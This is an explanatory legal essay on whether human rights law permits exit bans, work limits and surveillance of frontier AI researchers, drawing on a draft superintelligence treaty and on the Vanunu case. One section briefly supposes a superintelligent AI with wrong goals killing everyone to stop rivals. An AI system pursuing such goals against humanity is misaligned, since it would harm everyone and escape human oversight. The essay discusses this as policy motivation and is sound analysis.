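# Human rights limits on restricting the movement and work of AI researchers

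## The controls in question and the rights they touch

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building them. A government can try to control it by restricting physical inputs, such as chips and data centres, or by restricting people. Some proposals for preventing dangerous AI would restrict what AI researchers may work on, whom they may work for and, in the strictest versions, whether they may leave the country. Human rights law has rules on all of these restrictions, in documents that governments drew up between 1948 and 1966.

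Suppose a researcher who has spent four years training models at a frontier laboratory resigns and accepts a job with a company in another country. She has broken no law and copied no files, but she takes her know-how with her. She could write some of it down, such as which training methods failed. The rest is tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down and passes mainly through working together. Her government believes that this know-how would help a rival state, or help someone build a dangerous system. What may the government lawfully do about her?

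### What a state might do

A government could try to keep a researcher in the country with an exit ban, which is a state order forbidding her to leave, or by requiring an exit permit, which is official permission she must obtain before each trip abroad. It can also get the effect of a ban by refusing, cancelling or seizing her passport. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 2 of Protocol No. 4* (2025) counts all three passport measures as restrictions on leaving. The Court's registry wrote the guide, which does not bind the judges.

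The state could instead let the researcher travel freely but restrict where she works. It could enforce a non-compete agreement, a contract that bars an employee from joining or founding a competitor for a time after leaving. If she had worked for the government, it could impose a cooling-off period, during which she could not take certain jobs after leaving public service. It could also require a foreign-work permit, which is official permission to work for a foreign state or company.

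Controls on research, publication and contacts would affect a researcher even if she stayed where she was. A law or treaty might ban some AI research or place it under monitoring ("restricted research"). Officials might insist on reading her papers before publication, watch her messages, or limit her dealings with foreign colleagues. One order can impose several restrictions at once. An exit ban, for example, also prevents her from taking a job abroad and working in the laboratory there.

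### The rights

Article 13 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) proclaims a right to leave any country, including one's own, and to return to one's country. The Declaration is a UN General Assembly resolution, not a treaty, but Article 12(2) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR) sets out the same right to leave in treaty form. Article 2(2) of Protocol 4 to the European Convention on Human Rights also guarantees it in the European states that have ratified the protocol.

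The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the ICCPR, interprets Article 12 in *General Comment No. 27* (1999), the main guide to this right to leave. It reads the right broadly, as covering a week's holiday as well as emigration, without requiring the traveller to give a purpose. The right includes obtaining a passport and choosing a destination, provided the other state agrees to admit her, so a government that let the researcher fly to Toronto but not to Shenzhen would still be restricting it. Because the right belongs to everyone, a foreign engineer can invoke it against the country where she works as well as against her own.

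The UN Human Rights Committee also lists obstacles it has seen in practice, including demands for an exact travel route, unreasonable delays and the need for a supporting statement from an employer. An exit permit that required the laboratory's signature would closely resemble the last of these.

Making it more expensive to leave a country does not necessarily restrict the right to leave. In *Gorfunkel v. Russia* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights found no such restriction where the state suspended old-age pensions when people emigrated. By inference, a state might also be able to require a researcher to repay a retention bonus when she moves abroad without restricting that right.

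The right to take the job falls under the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (ICESCR). Article 6 protects the opportunity to earn a living by freely chosen or accepted work. This guarantee is weaker than the right to leave, because under Article 2(1) states undertake to achieve the Covenant's rights "progressively" and within their available resources. That wording suits a duty to create jobs better than a duty not to forbid them, since a government that blocks an offer the researcher already holds can hardly claim that it lacks the funds to allow it. Article 4 lets states limit these rights only by law, only in ways compatible with the nature of the rights, and only to promote the general welfare in a democratic society.

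Under Article 15 of the ICESCR, states recognise everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress, undertake to respect the freedom that research needs, and recognise the value of international scientific contacts. The UN committee for that treaty interpreted these duties in its General Comment No. 25 (2020). Article 19 of the ICCPR protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information across frontiers, which includes most scientific publishing. It allows restrictions that are lawful and necessary for listed aims such as national security. Article 17 of the ICCPR forbids arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy and correspondence, which is relevant to any scheme for monitoring researchers' messages.

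### The necessity and proportionality test

States may restrict every one of these rights, so the argument is about the conditions. Paragraphs 11 to 16 of General Comment No. 27 set out the conditions for restricting the right to leave. A restriction must meet all of them, except under a derogation (the formal, temporary suspension of some treaty rights in a public emergency). An everyday example of a restriction is a health officer forbidding a man with infectious tuberculosis to board a long flight he has booked.

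The first requirement is a law that itself states when officials may stop a passenger. The UN Human Rights Committee calls for precise criteria and rules out "unfettered discretion". A statute on infectious disease would meet this standard if it named the illnesses and the responsible officer. A power to stop anyone whose travel seems undesirable would leave officials too much discretion.

The officer then needs a permitted aim, which here is public health. Article 12(3) allows only national security, public order, public health or morals, and the rights and freedoms of others.

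Next, the measure must be able to achieve that aim. Tuberculosis spreads through the air, so keeping the man off the aircraft protects the people who would have sat near him. If he had a broken leg instead, the order would fail this test because it would protect nobody.

The order must also be the least intrusive measure that would work. If a few weeks of treatment would make him safe to fly, the officer may stop him from flying for those weeks but not for a year. Even the least intrusive order must not do more harm than it prevents, so a small risk of infection may not justify keeping him from a dying parent.

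Finally, officials must apply the law properly to each individual. For a hospital patient, that means testing him, giving him reasons and deciding quickly, rather than barring everyone who slept on his ward from travelling.

Protocol 4 allows restrictions only for a closed list of aims, and the European Court of Human Rights points out that the drafters left the country's economic well-being off it. A European state bound by the Protocol therefore could not keep a researcher at home because her departure would hurt the national AI industry. It would have to justify the restriction on security grounds or under another listed aim. That requirement is fairly easy to meet, because one model can serve both commerce and defence, and the Court reads the aims flexibly and seldom doubts the one a government gives. The ICESCR may allow restrictions for economic reasons, since "general welfare" could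 plausibly include prosperity.

The later conditions of the test are harder to meet. A government would have to show that keeping the researcher in the country keeps the know-how there, and that no milder measure, such as a duty of confidentiality or a year away from direct competitors, would be enough. It would also have to show that she in particular is a risk. A laboratory can test the tuberculosis patient for the bacterium, but no comparable test shows whether a researcher will pass on what she knows. The patient's order also ends when treatment has worked, whereas nobody can say in advance when the researcher's know-how will stop mattering. The UN Human Rights Committee has said that merely holding "State secrets" is not a sufficient ground for stopping someone from leaving.

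The comment sets two further limits that matter for restrictions on a whole profession. First, "the relation between right and restriction, between norm and exception, must not be reversed". Requiring every AI researcher to get a permit for every trip would reverse it by making free movement the exception. Second, the Committee calls it a clear violation to restrict movement by distinctions such as national origin. This would cover a travel ban that applied only to researchers born in a rival country.

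When the United States ratified the ICCPR, however, it recorded its understanding that such distinctions are permissible if they are at least rationally related to a legitimate governmental objective. The Dutch government's database page of reservations and objections, *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights*, contains both this text and the 1993 complaints from Sweden and Finland that the understanding was in substance a reservation. The dispute matters for AI because a government worried about espionage may want to sort people by origin first.

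### Who decides, and how far a government may judge for itself

In Europe, a government makes the first judgement about its own security, but the European Court of Human Rights can review it. The Court allows national authorities a "margin of appreciation", which is some room to weigh the need for a measure. It looks for a pressing social need and for reasons that are relevant and sufficient. The evidence must be concrete and must show that the risk still exists. If other European states have no comparable restriction, the government needs a particularly compelling justification for keeping its own. An exit ban for AI researchers would probably have to meet that higher standard, at least for the first state to try one.

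The Court also expects domestic courts to examine whether a restriction is proportionate as well as lawful, and normally to have the final say over the executive. Officials must periodically reassess a long restriction if they keep it in place. Even a short restriction must pursue one of the listed aims, as the Court held in *Baumann v. France* (2001), where the restriction lasted only about a month.

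Secret evidence complicates this, but courts can still review the case. In *Dedu v. Romania* (2024) the authorities had disciplined a senior secret service officer on the basis of a classified document. The Court accepted the measure as lawful because the officer had access to the document himself, and two levels of domestic courts had seen it and answered his arguments. A government that wanted to stop an AI researcher based on secret intelligence could follow that model, but not if it told the judges to trust it without showing them the evidence.

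The ICCPR has weaker enforcement. The UN Human Rights Committee examines reports from governments, but it hears individual complaints only against states that have joined a separate treaty, the *Optional Protocol to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights*, which has 116 parties. South Korea and Germany have joined, but the United States, China, the United Kingdom and Israel have not, so a researcher who lost in the courts of one of those four countries could not take her case to the Committee.

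### Which treaties bind which states

The table draws on lists, last changed in July 2024, from the UN refugee agency (UNHCR) of the parties to the *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* and the *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights*. It uses Germany as an example of a typical EU state. Only members of the Council of Europe can join Protocol 4, and the Court's guide lists Greece, Switzerland, Turkey and the United Kingdom as members that have not ratified it. Greece is in the EU, so an EU state is not necessarily bound by the protocol.

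| State | ICCPR (leaving, expression, privacy) | ICESCR (work, research) | Protocol 4 (leaving) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Party since 1992 | Signed 1977, not ratified | Not eligible |
| China | Signed 1998, not ratified | Party since 2001 | Not eligible |
| United Kingdom | Party since 1976 | Party since 1976 | Signed 1963, not ratified |
| Israel | Party since 1991 | Party since 1991 | Not eligible |
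| South Korea | Party since 1990 | Party since 1990 | Not eligible |
| Germany | Party since 1973 | Party since 1973 | Party |

The United States has a treaty duty to respect the right to leave a country but none on the choice of work or the freedom of research, while China has treaty duties on work and research but none on the right to leave.

Signing a treaty signals to other states that a government supports it and may join it. The government accepts the treaty's obligations later, when it ratifies. In between, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) requires a signatory not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose, which is a much weaker duty than complying with each article. When China signed the ICCPR in October 1998, Human Rights Watch noted in *China Signs Human Rights Treaty* (1998) that the National People's Congress still had to ratify it and that the government had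 given no timetable. UNHCR still listed China as a non-party more than 25 years later. The United States has gone even longer without ratifying the ICESCR, which it signed in October 1977 according to the *United States of America Ratification History*, an undated table.

Britain's reason for staying out of Protocol 4 concerns the right to enter the country and has little to do with stopping people from leaving. The minister Denis MacShane told Parliament that the extent of the Protocol's obligation on the right of entry was unclear (Hansard, 2003).

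National courts might not apply a treaty directly, even after their country has ratified it. When the United States ratified the ICCPR, it declared Articles 1 to 27 "not self-executing", so American courts will not apply Article 12 unless Congress passes a statute to implement it. The United States still has obligations to other states under the treaty, and the Netherlands stated in 1993 that it did not regard such declarations as changing the treaty's legal effect for the United States. In a further declaration, recorded in the Dutch government database, the United States said that states should wherever possible avoid restricting the Covenant's rights, even where the Covenant permits restrictions, and critics of American exit bans could cite this.

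So the researcher's position depends heavily on where her laboratory is. In Munich she could challenge an exit ban in the German courts and then in the European Court in Strasbourg. In Seoul she could go from the national courts to the UN Committee. In London the Human Rights Act 1998 lets judges apply most of the European Convention, but not Protocol 4. In San Francisco she would have to rely on the US Constitution and federal statutes. In Beijing neither treaty on the right to leave would bind the government, and her best treaty argument would concern the job and the research she was leaving for.

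## The case for strict controls on AI researchers

The most detailed proposal for controlling AI researchers comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in Berkeley. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty to halt progress, possibly for decades, towards AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Most of the treaty's fifteen articles concern chips and institutions, but Articles VIII and IX cover research and the people who do it.

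### From chips to researchers

The case for strict controls starts with the risk that a superintelligent AI system with the wrong goals might kill everyone, either to stop people from building a rival or as a side effect of pursuing something else. Developers train AI systems rather than writing their goals line by line, and nobody can yet inspect a trained system well enough to know how it would act in a new situation. Scher and colleagues think developers are not on course to prevent such a disaster, but their argument doesn't depend on the reader being as pessimistic. They write that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10%, and that governments already take strict precautions against nuclear accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

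AI improves because developers use more chips, better data and better algorithms (here, mainly the methods for training a model). Chips are the easiest to control, since very few companies make the best ones and the largest data centres use as much electricity as a small city. But if governments limited only chips, researchers could still improve the algorithms. In the past, the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen each year to about a third of the previous year's amount.

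More efficient training methods could undermine the treaty's limits on computation. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than developers used for models near the frontier in 2025. People could keep up to 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, outside monitored buildings, because 16 of them would need about two years to reach the limit. After three more years of progress at the historical rate, a developer would need only a twenty-seventh of the computation for the same result, and the 16 chips could finish in about four weeks. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone was equivalent to about two years of progress.

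Governments could respond by monitoring smaller and smaller groups of chips, and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong anyway. They would rather stop the research, although they call restricting research controversial and normally a bad idea. This is a serious answer to the objection that controls on researchers go further than necessary, because such monitoring would intrude on far more people.

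A court applying the proportionality test would also ask how much the controls reduce the risk, and the 10% figure does not measure that. Supporters can reply that even a small reduction matters, because in a world of eight billion people, cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average. But the same arithmetic would justify almost any restriction that had a slight chance of helping, so a court would have good reason to ask for evidence about the controls' effect as well as about the danger.

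### How bad the outcome would have to be

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers how much danger would justify intrusive policing. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far the balls have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

He hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By this he means a world in which states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing even very serious crimes, governments cannot reliably solve the gravest global problems together, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. He counts as devastation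 anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. He argues that even people highly suspicious of government surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if it were truly necessary to prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions.

Bostrom does not claim that the "truly necessary" condition holds. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* later describes its reflections as a pro tanto reason (one that other reasons may outweigh) for stronger surveillance and preventive policing.

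The Next Web (2019) listed the paper's four ways of making the world safer: restricting technological development, reducing the variety of human motives, very effective preventive policing, and effective global governance. The draft treaty relies mainly on the first and the last. Its controls on researchers also resemble a narrower measure for biology. Bostrom suggests that governments could run background checks on the staff of some laboratories and monitor them. He describes such targeted measures as partial protection against a limited set of dangers.

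*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. That objection is weaker against the argument about AI, because Scher and colleagues mainly fear that developers who mean no harm will lose control of what they build.

One of Bostrom's own examples is harder for supporters of a research ban to answer. He imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, and that the US government therefore banned physics research outside secure facilities. Some of the physicists who lost their field would guess the reason and tell their colleagues, and scientists abroad would discover it independently. The treaty's supporters can reply that a bomb-maker in this story needs only the idea, whereas someone with a new training method still needs chips, but this reply becomes weaker as the methods need fewer chips.

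### What the treaty would forbid

Article VIII would restrict research that materially advances progress towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. The restrictions would cover better ways to train general-purpose systems, methods for spreading training across unmonitored sites, and advances in the design and manufacture of AI chips. Researchers could still work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling.

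An international technical body would divide restricted research into "controlled" work, which governments would monitor, and "prohibited" work, which they would ban. Governments would also promise not to assist, encourage or share prohibited research, including by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it. The article addresses states, but each state would have to stop prohibited research by anyone in its jurisdiction, so the ban would probably apply to a professor who taught a prohibited method to her students. Scher and colleagues cite the American "born secret" rule as a precedent. That rule makes nuclear weapons information secret from the moment anyone produces it.

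If delay posed a security risk, the head of the technical body could immediately change the boundary between legal and illegal research. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approved it. This speed suits a fast-moving field, but a researcher would find it hard to know whether her project would still be legal next month, and under human rights law, restrictions should rest on clear rules. She could at least ask the body to explain or change the boundary.

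Under Article IX, each government would have an agency keep in touch with researchers near the restricted areas, explain the rules and punish violations. Penalties would have to be proportionate and strong enough to deter. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues say that penalties may need to be severe, and cite the fines and prison terms for disclosing American nuclear secrets. In a footnote, they suggest that states might explore treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. Scher and colleagues also propose incentives, such as those that kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work.

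To check compliance, the article proposes that American and Chinese officials could interview people who once worked on restricted topics or who now work in adjacent areas, and the researcher's own government could oversee the interview. Officials could also monitor where these people work, and auditors from the two countries could be based in high-risk organisations. The draft sets no end date for the employment monitoring, so a researcher who left her laboratory at thirty might still be monitored at sixty, even if she had never broken a rule.

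### How many people the controls would reach

Scher and colleagues argue that there are few enough top AI researchers for governments to keep track of a significant fraction of them. They give estimates for several groups:

| Group | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier AI development | Probably hundreds | Common belief and one interview |
| Technical staff of top AI companies | About 5,000 | 2,708 names listed for six models, rounded up |
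| Attendees of top AI conferences | About 70,000 | No method given |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | About 1 million | Company headcounts |
| People with basic technical AI knowledge | Millions or tens of millions | Users of AI platforms and courses |

The smallest estimate matters most to the argument that the controls would be narrow, but it has the weakest support. It comes from an interview with David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research laboratory, who said he would trust "sub-150" people with the computing budget for a frontier model. He was judging whom to put in charge of an expensive project, and many more people may know enough to help a rival. The figure of 5,000 is based on published lists of contributors, with an allowance for companies such as Anthropic and xAI that do not provide enough detail for their contributors to be counted.

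The wording of Article IX also increases the number of people the controls would cover. If "adjacent areas" included most attendees of the large conferences, the controls would cover more than ten times as many people as the top companies employ on their technical staff. A government would then find it hard to show that each person it monitored was a risk, as the proportionality test requires.

### How governments might check on individuals

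Aaron Scher, the treaty's first author, returned to enforcement in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which catalogues 28 ways to gain confidence that countries are obeying a research ban. Many concern chips, models or company records, but several would affect researchers directly.

Intelligence agencies could monitor the communications of people likely to do banned research, interview those close to them, and check financial records for signs of secret projects. Investigators could search property and computers under a warrant, or run sting operations in which officers pretend to recruit for an illegal project. At work, a researcher might have to use a computer with monitoring software, leave her phone outside a secure room, register her plans before starting and submit her results before publishing. Scher also includes polygraphs, though he acknowledges that scientists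 have not shown them to be reliable for screening. He thinks a weak signal could still prompt further investigation; for an innocent researcher, that might mean a search of her home.

He presents the list as a range of options, some of which may prove undesirable. He expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to work best for finding secret projects. He prefers to monitor known organisations through automated checks of code and of the tasks people give to AI systems.

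Scher expects most people and companies to obey a ban because they would fear punishment, which could plausibly include prison, and because investors would withdraw their money. He guesses that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative and says it depends on how credible the enforcement is. If 5,000 people had been doing this research, the remaining effort would equal the work of 50 to 500 people, about the size of the group that Scher and colleagues consider critical. The ban's effect would therefore depend heavily on who continued and how many chips they had.

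The case for controlling people may also weaken with time. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any treaty takes effect. AI systems are easy to copy and harder to detect than human researchers, so a secret project might then need only chips and a capable model. But closely monitoring an AI system raises fewer legal objections than closely monitoring a person.

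### Whether researchers could leave

Neither the treaty nor Scher's list of 28 mechanisms contains an exit ban or an exit permit. Some of the treaty's provisions protect movement. Article X forbids governments to retaliate against whistleblowers by restricting their movement, and requires states to offer them asylum, travel documents and secure transit. The treaty does allow officials to inspect people leaving a suspected site before an inspection. Article XII mentions visa bans as one form of pressure on a state or group suspected of building superintelligence, but these stop people from entering a country rather than leaving it.

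An exit ban would fit badly with this scheme. A researcher who knew of a secret government project might need to escape abroad before she could report it safely, and a government with exit permits could refuse her one. A worldwide ban on the research also removes much of the reason to keep her at home, because she could not lawfully continue it in another member state. Countries outside the treaty would remain a problem, and the proposal is to deny them chips and, if necessary, to use sanctions or force.

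Governments competing over AI have a stronger motive to stop researchers from leaving. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner argued for keeping American AI secrets from China. He thought a lead of a year or two would give American developers time to make superintelligence safe, whereas a lead of a month or two would mean a reckless race.

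Aschenbrenner wrote that thousands of people at the laboratories had access to the most important secrets, and that a Chinese laboratory could offer any of them $100 million. He called for "extreme personnel vetting", security clearances, regular integrity tests, and "constant monitoring and substantially reduced freedoms to leave". He did not say whether he meant leaving the job, the country or both. He thought probably only dozens of people at a laboratory needed to know the key details of any one breakthrough, so the closest vetting and monitoring could be limited to a small group.

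Aschenbrenner also pointed to trading firms, which keep their secrets even though an employee could give away the firm's advantage in an hour's conversation. That example weakens the case for an exit ban, since a trading firm has no power to stop its employees from going abroad. He would reply that foreign intelligence services will try much harder to get AI secrets than competitors do to get trading strategies.

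Critics have questioned both Aschenbrenner's forecast and his nationalism. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) argues that his prediction of human-level AI by 2027 rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny. *Against Aschenbrenner* makes the more basic objection that describing AI as a national security contest makes the dangerous world he describes more likely. If so, a government that adopts exit controls for safety could encourage its rivals to race.

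Laboratories have since tightened some of their security. Wilkins, in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*, cites a *Financial Times* report about new physical controls at OpenAI's offices. Such measures protect buildings and computers but do not restrict where former employees may go. Government policy moved less in Aschenbrenner's direction. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds that commercial deals and looser export controls diverged from the security response Aschenbrenner had expected.

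### The authors' warnings and safeguards

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the treaty's powers, for example in tracking researchers, but argue that the present course carries a much greater risk of authoritarian rule. They expect that, without a treaty, a private company would build superintelligence, perhaps with government help, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in existence. This argument compares the treaty only with an unrestricted race. To show that the controls on researchers are necessary, they would also need to compare it with a treaty that had the same rules for chips but weaker powers over individuals.

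They suggest international control, narrowly defined powers and transparency as safeguards, but do not work out how these would operate inside each country. Scher's later paper is more specific. He warns of political repression, surveillance overreach and the suppression of legitimate research, and adds that well-meaning officials could do damage by enforcing a ban clumsily. To limit these harms, he suggests that software do most of the monitoring and refer a case to a human only when needed, and that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches.

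Some of these safeguards protect countries better than they protect people. When a researcher's own government oversees her interview with foreign officials, it can stop them from mistreating her, but it can also hear everything she says. The treaty's members would review how the agreement was working every three years, but nobody would have to review whether a particular researcher still needed monitoring. Only states can use the treaty's dispute procedure, so a researcher whose government wrongly accused her of prohibited research would have to rely on that government's courts.

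## The case for confining someone who knows secrets: Mordechai Vanunu

Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at an Israeli nuclear plant, has repeatedly asked Israel's courts since 2004 to let him leave the country, and they have refused every time. His is the clearest example of a democracy confining a person for what he still knows, because Israel has contested elections and independent courts, and he has already served his prison sentence. His case is therefore relevant to any AI researcher who would have to rely on her own country's courts.

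### Dimona and the prison sentence

Vanunu started work in 1976 at the Negev Nuclear Research Center, a highly secret site near Dimona. Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons. *40 years later* (Hall, 2026) recounts how he secretly photographed the plant, resigned in October 1985, and gave his pictures and information to *The Sunday Times* in London in September 1986. His information led to the conclusion that Israel was producing enough material for up to 150 nuclear weapons.

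Before the newspaper published the story, agents of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, lured Vanunu to Rome, drugged him and took him to Israel by ship. A court tried him in secret and in March 1988 sentenced him to 18 years for treason and espionage. He spent 11 of those years in solitary confinement and left prison on 21 April 2004.

### The two orders

Two days before Vanunu's release, the Minister of the Interior signed an order forbidding him to leave Israel for twelve months, and the head of the army's Home Front Command signed another placing him under police supervision for six months. The second order required him to tell the police before moving house or spending a night elsewhere. Without permission, he could not enter a foreign embassy or go within 500 metres of an airport, marina, border crossing or border. The order also barred him from Internet chatrooms and from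 any contact with foreigners, although officials could approve particular meetings. Human Rights Watch (2004) reported that he was also forbidden to discuss his work at Dimona with anyone.

Both officials relied on emergency powers that were more than half a century old. The general used the Defence (Emergency) Regulations, which the British authorities in Palestine issued in 1945 and Israel later kept. They also provide for curfews, house demolitions and military trials of civilians without appeal. The minister used a 1948 regulation that allows him to stop a person from leaving the country if there is reason to suspect that the departure might endanger state security. Until a 1961 amendment, the 1948 rules also required everyone to get an exit permit before going abroad.

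The government considered detaining Vanunu without trial, but decided that this would be too severe after such a long prison sentence. The security agencies then asked for strict limits on his movements, but officials chose milder ones because of the Attorney General's opinion.

### Why the High Court upheld them in 2004

Vanunu and the Association for Civil Rights in Israel challenged both orders in the High Court of Justice, the Supreme Court's name when it reviews government decisions. In July 2004, three judges unanimously dismissed the petition (Supreme Court of Israel, 2004).

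The judges first refused to strike down the emergency regulations. The court had upheld them many times since 1948, and Israel's Basic Law: Human Dignity and Liberty, which guarantees everyone the freedom to leave the country, does not invalidate earlier laws. But they held that officials had to use the old powers with the newer rights in mind. The judges therefore asked whether each order served its purpose in Vanunu's case and whether the harm to him was proportionate.

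The evidence that Vanunu wanted to disclose more came largely from his own letters. In November 1998 he promised to publish all the secrets he had about Israel's nuclear weapons as soon as he was free. In December 2000 he wrote that he would be willing to work for foreign espionage agencies. In a 2003 letter he set a price of a million dollars for an exclusive interview connected with his book.

He also seemed to have more to disclose. Before his release, officials searched his cell and found notebooks in which he had reconstructed the plant's installations and processes from memory, with many diagrams. Some of the information came from departments he had no authorization to enter. His lawyers argued that he had been exercising his memory in isolation, but the judges found this hard to believe, partly because he had translated his Hebrew notes into English. Experts told the court that the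 notebooks contained unpublished secret information, and the judges accepted that publishing it could damage Israel's security.

On proportionality, the judges reasoned that a partial travel restriction would not work, because Israel could not control what Vanunu did abroad. They also counted in the minister's favour that he had limited the exit ban to twelve months and would have to reconsider the risk before issuing another.

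The judges conceded that the restrictions inside Israel were not very effective, but they attributed this to the general's leniency and thought Vanunu had no cause to complain. This is a weak answer under the necessity and proportionality test, because a restriction can be too mild to stop a leak and still take away much of a person's ordinary life.

The exit ban had a stronger basis. The UN Human Rights Committee says that merely holding state secrets is not enough to stop someone from leaving a country, but the Israeli judges had also found that Vanunu had said he intended to reveal them. The European Court of Human Rights has reasoned differently about people who once had access to state secrets, but Israel is outside its jurisdiction.

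### Evidence that he could not see

The court heard part of the case behind closed doors. Vanunu and his lawyers could examine the notebooks and attend the judges' discussion of why he had written them. But they were not in the room when the judges heard the experts on what secrets he still held. His lawyers had agreed to this, and they saw only the unclassified parts of the experts' written opinions.

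Unlike the officer in *Dedu v. Romania*, Vanunu could not see all the classified evidence against him. He knew what was in his own notebooks, but he could not challenge the full expert opinion on how much harm publication would do. His side's expert, Frank Barnaby, had questioned him for *The Sunday Times* in 1986 and wrote that the questioning had drawn out everything Vanunu knew, but Barnaby could not answer the confidential parts of the state's evidence.

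This became a bigger problem as the information aged. When the court considered the restrictions again in December 2013, the state used another closed session to argue that what Vanunu had learned by 1985 was still dangerous, according to Bob's *High Court*. Chief Justice Asher Grunis wrote that the evidence suggested Vanunu still had privileged information, according to Israel Hayom's *High Court affirms restrictions on nuclear spy Mordechai Vanunu*. Nobody outside the closed session could check this. Details of a plant's layout might stay sensitive for as long as the plant operates, or foreign experts might have worked them out long before. +972 Magazine's *Israel renews restrictions on nuclear whistleblower Mordechai Vanunu* argues that a simple Internet search would lead to nearly everything he knew, but it too was written without access to the confidential evidence.

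### Renewals, prosecutions and a half-hour conversation

At first the army renewed its order every six months. By October 2010 Vanunu was bringing his fifth petition against the restrictions, according to Amnesty International's *Israel* (2010). The courts described the orders as preventive, but he could go to prison for breaking them even if he revealed no secrets.

In April 2007 a court convicted Vanunu of speaking to foreigners and sentenced him to six months in prison, reduced to three on appeal. He asked to do community service instead, but only in east Jerusalem, because he feared harassment from Jews in the west of the city. The Supreme Court offered him service in the west, and when he refused, the judges sent him to prison (Glickman, 2010, *Vanunu refuses community service in west J'lem, sent to jail*). He spent 11 weeks of 2010 in solitary confinement. Amnesty International considered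 him a prisoner of conscience during that time and called for his immediate release.

At the 2013 hearing his lawyer, Avigdor Feldman, pointed out that nobody had accused Vanunu of telling these foreigners anything about nuclear weapons, and added that Vanunu could have revealed secrets remotely if he had wanted to. The judges replied that he might fare better if he strictly followed the restrictions for some time. They noted that officials had approved both meetings with foreigners that he had asked permission for. But in 2014 the authorities refused to let him visit London for three days, although 54 members of the British Parliament had signed an invitation for him to speak there.

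Nearly 11 years after his release, Vanunu received a small concession. According to +972 Magazine's *High Court*, he could now talk to a foreigner without permission, but only once with each person, and only if the conversation was unplanned, face to face, in a public place and no longer than 30 minutes. His lawyer, Michael Sfard, objected that Vanunu would have to time his conversations and ignore anyone he met a second time. Vanunu lived among many foreigners in East Jerusalem and could not always tell who was one. He gave up the concession, but the judges approved it anyway and left the other restrictions in place. In April 2015 police arrested him in a bookshop on suspicion of talking to two tourists for more than half an hour.

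Later that year police seized his computers and phone after he gave an interview to Israeli television. Amnesty International's Philip Luther said the authorities were determined "to punish and make an example of him". Prosecutors charged him in 2016 for giving the interview, meeting two foreigners three years earlier, and moving to another flat at the same address without telling the police. In July 2017 a court gave him a two-month suspended sentence and 120 hours of community service.

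### The 2019 ruling and his position now

In December 2019 the Supreme Court again refused to let Vanunu leave Israel. Its reasons, as summarised in the Irish Times' *Nuclear whistleblower Vanunu denied permission to leave Israel*, were much like those of 2004: he had secret information that he had not revealed, revealing it would be dangerous, and he wanted to do so. The Jewish Press (2019) reported that the state relied partly on Facebook posts in which it said he had declared this intention. Vanunu replied that he had no damaging secrets left, that his information was 34 years old and that the restrictions had become stricter although he was less dangerous than before. Justice Noam Solberg accepted the state's view, but the judges asked officials to keep looking for ways to ease his life within Israel.

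Vanunu last announced a renewal in July 2024, when he posted that all the restrictions would continue for another year. By then they had lasted 20 years, longer than his prison sentence. His account no longer exists. In September 2026, Hall still described him as unable to leave the country but gave no date for any renewal after 2024.

### Whether an order like this can go on indefinitely

Israel's best argument is that the danger from a secret does not end with a prison sentence. If Vanunu still knows something harmful and means to publish it, his release does not reduce the risk, and a fixed end date for the restrictions would be arbitrary. Keeping him in Israel also lets the police arrest him if he talks. He could still pass on a secret by telephone from Jerusalem, but he would then face another trial, whereas in Oslo he might be beyond the reach of Israeli courts.

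+972 Magazine replied that Vanunu, of all people, would not expect to be safe from Israel's security services abroad. This may well be true, but no government could tell a court that it had a milder measure available because it could kidnap him again.

Human Rights Watch made a stronger objection, that Israel should enforce Vanunu's duty of secrecy by prosecuting him if he breached it. In its view, the orders punished him without a trial or even an accusation of a new offence. Israel would answer that prosecution comes too late, because publishing a secret cannot be undone. The strength of that answer depends on how much harm the remaining information could do, and the evidence about that is confidential.

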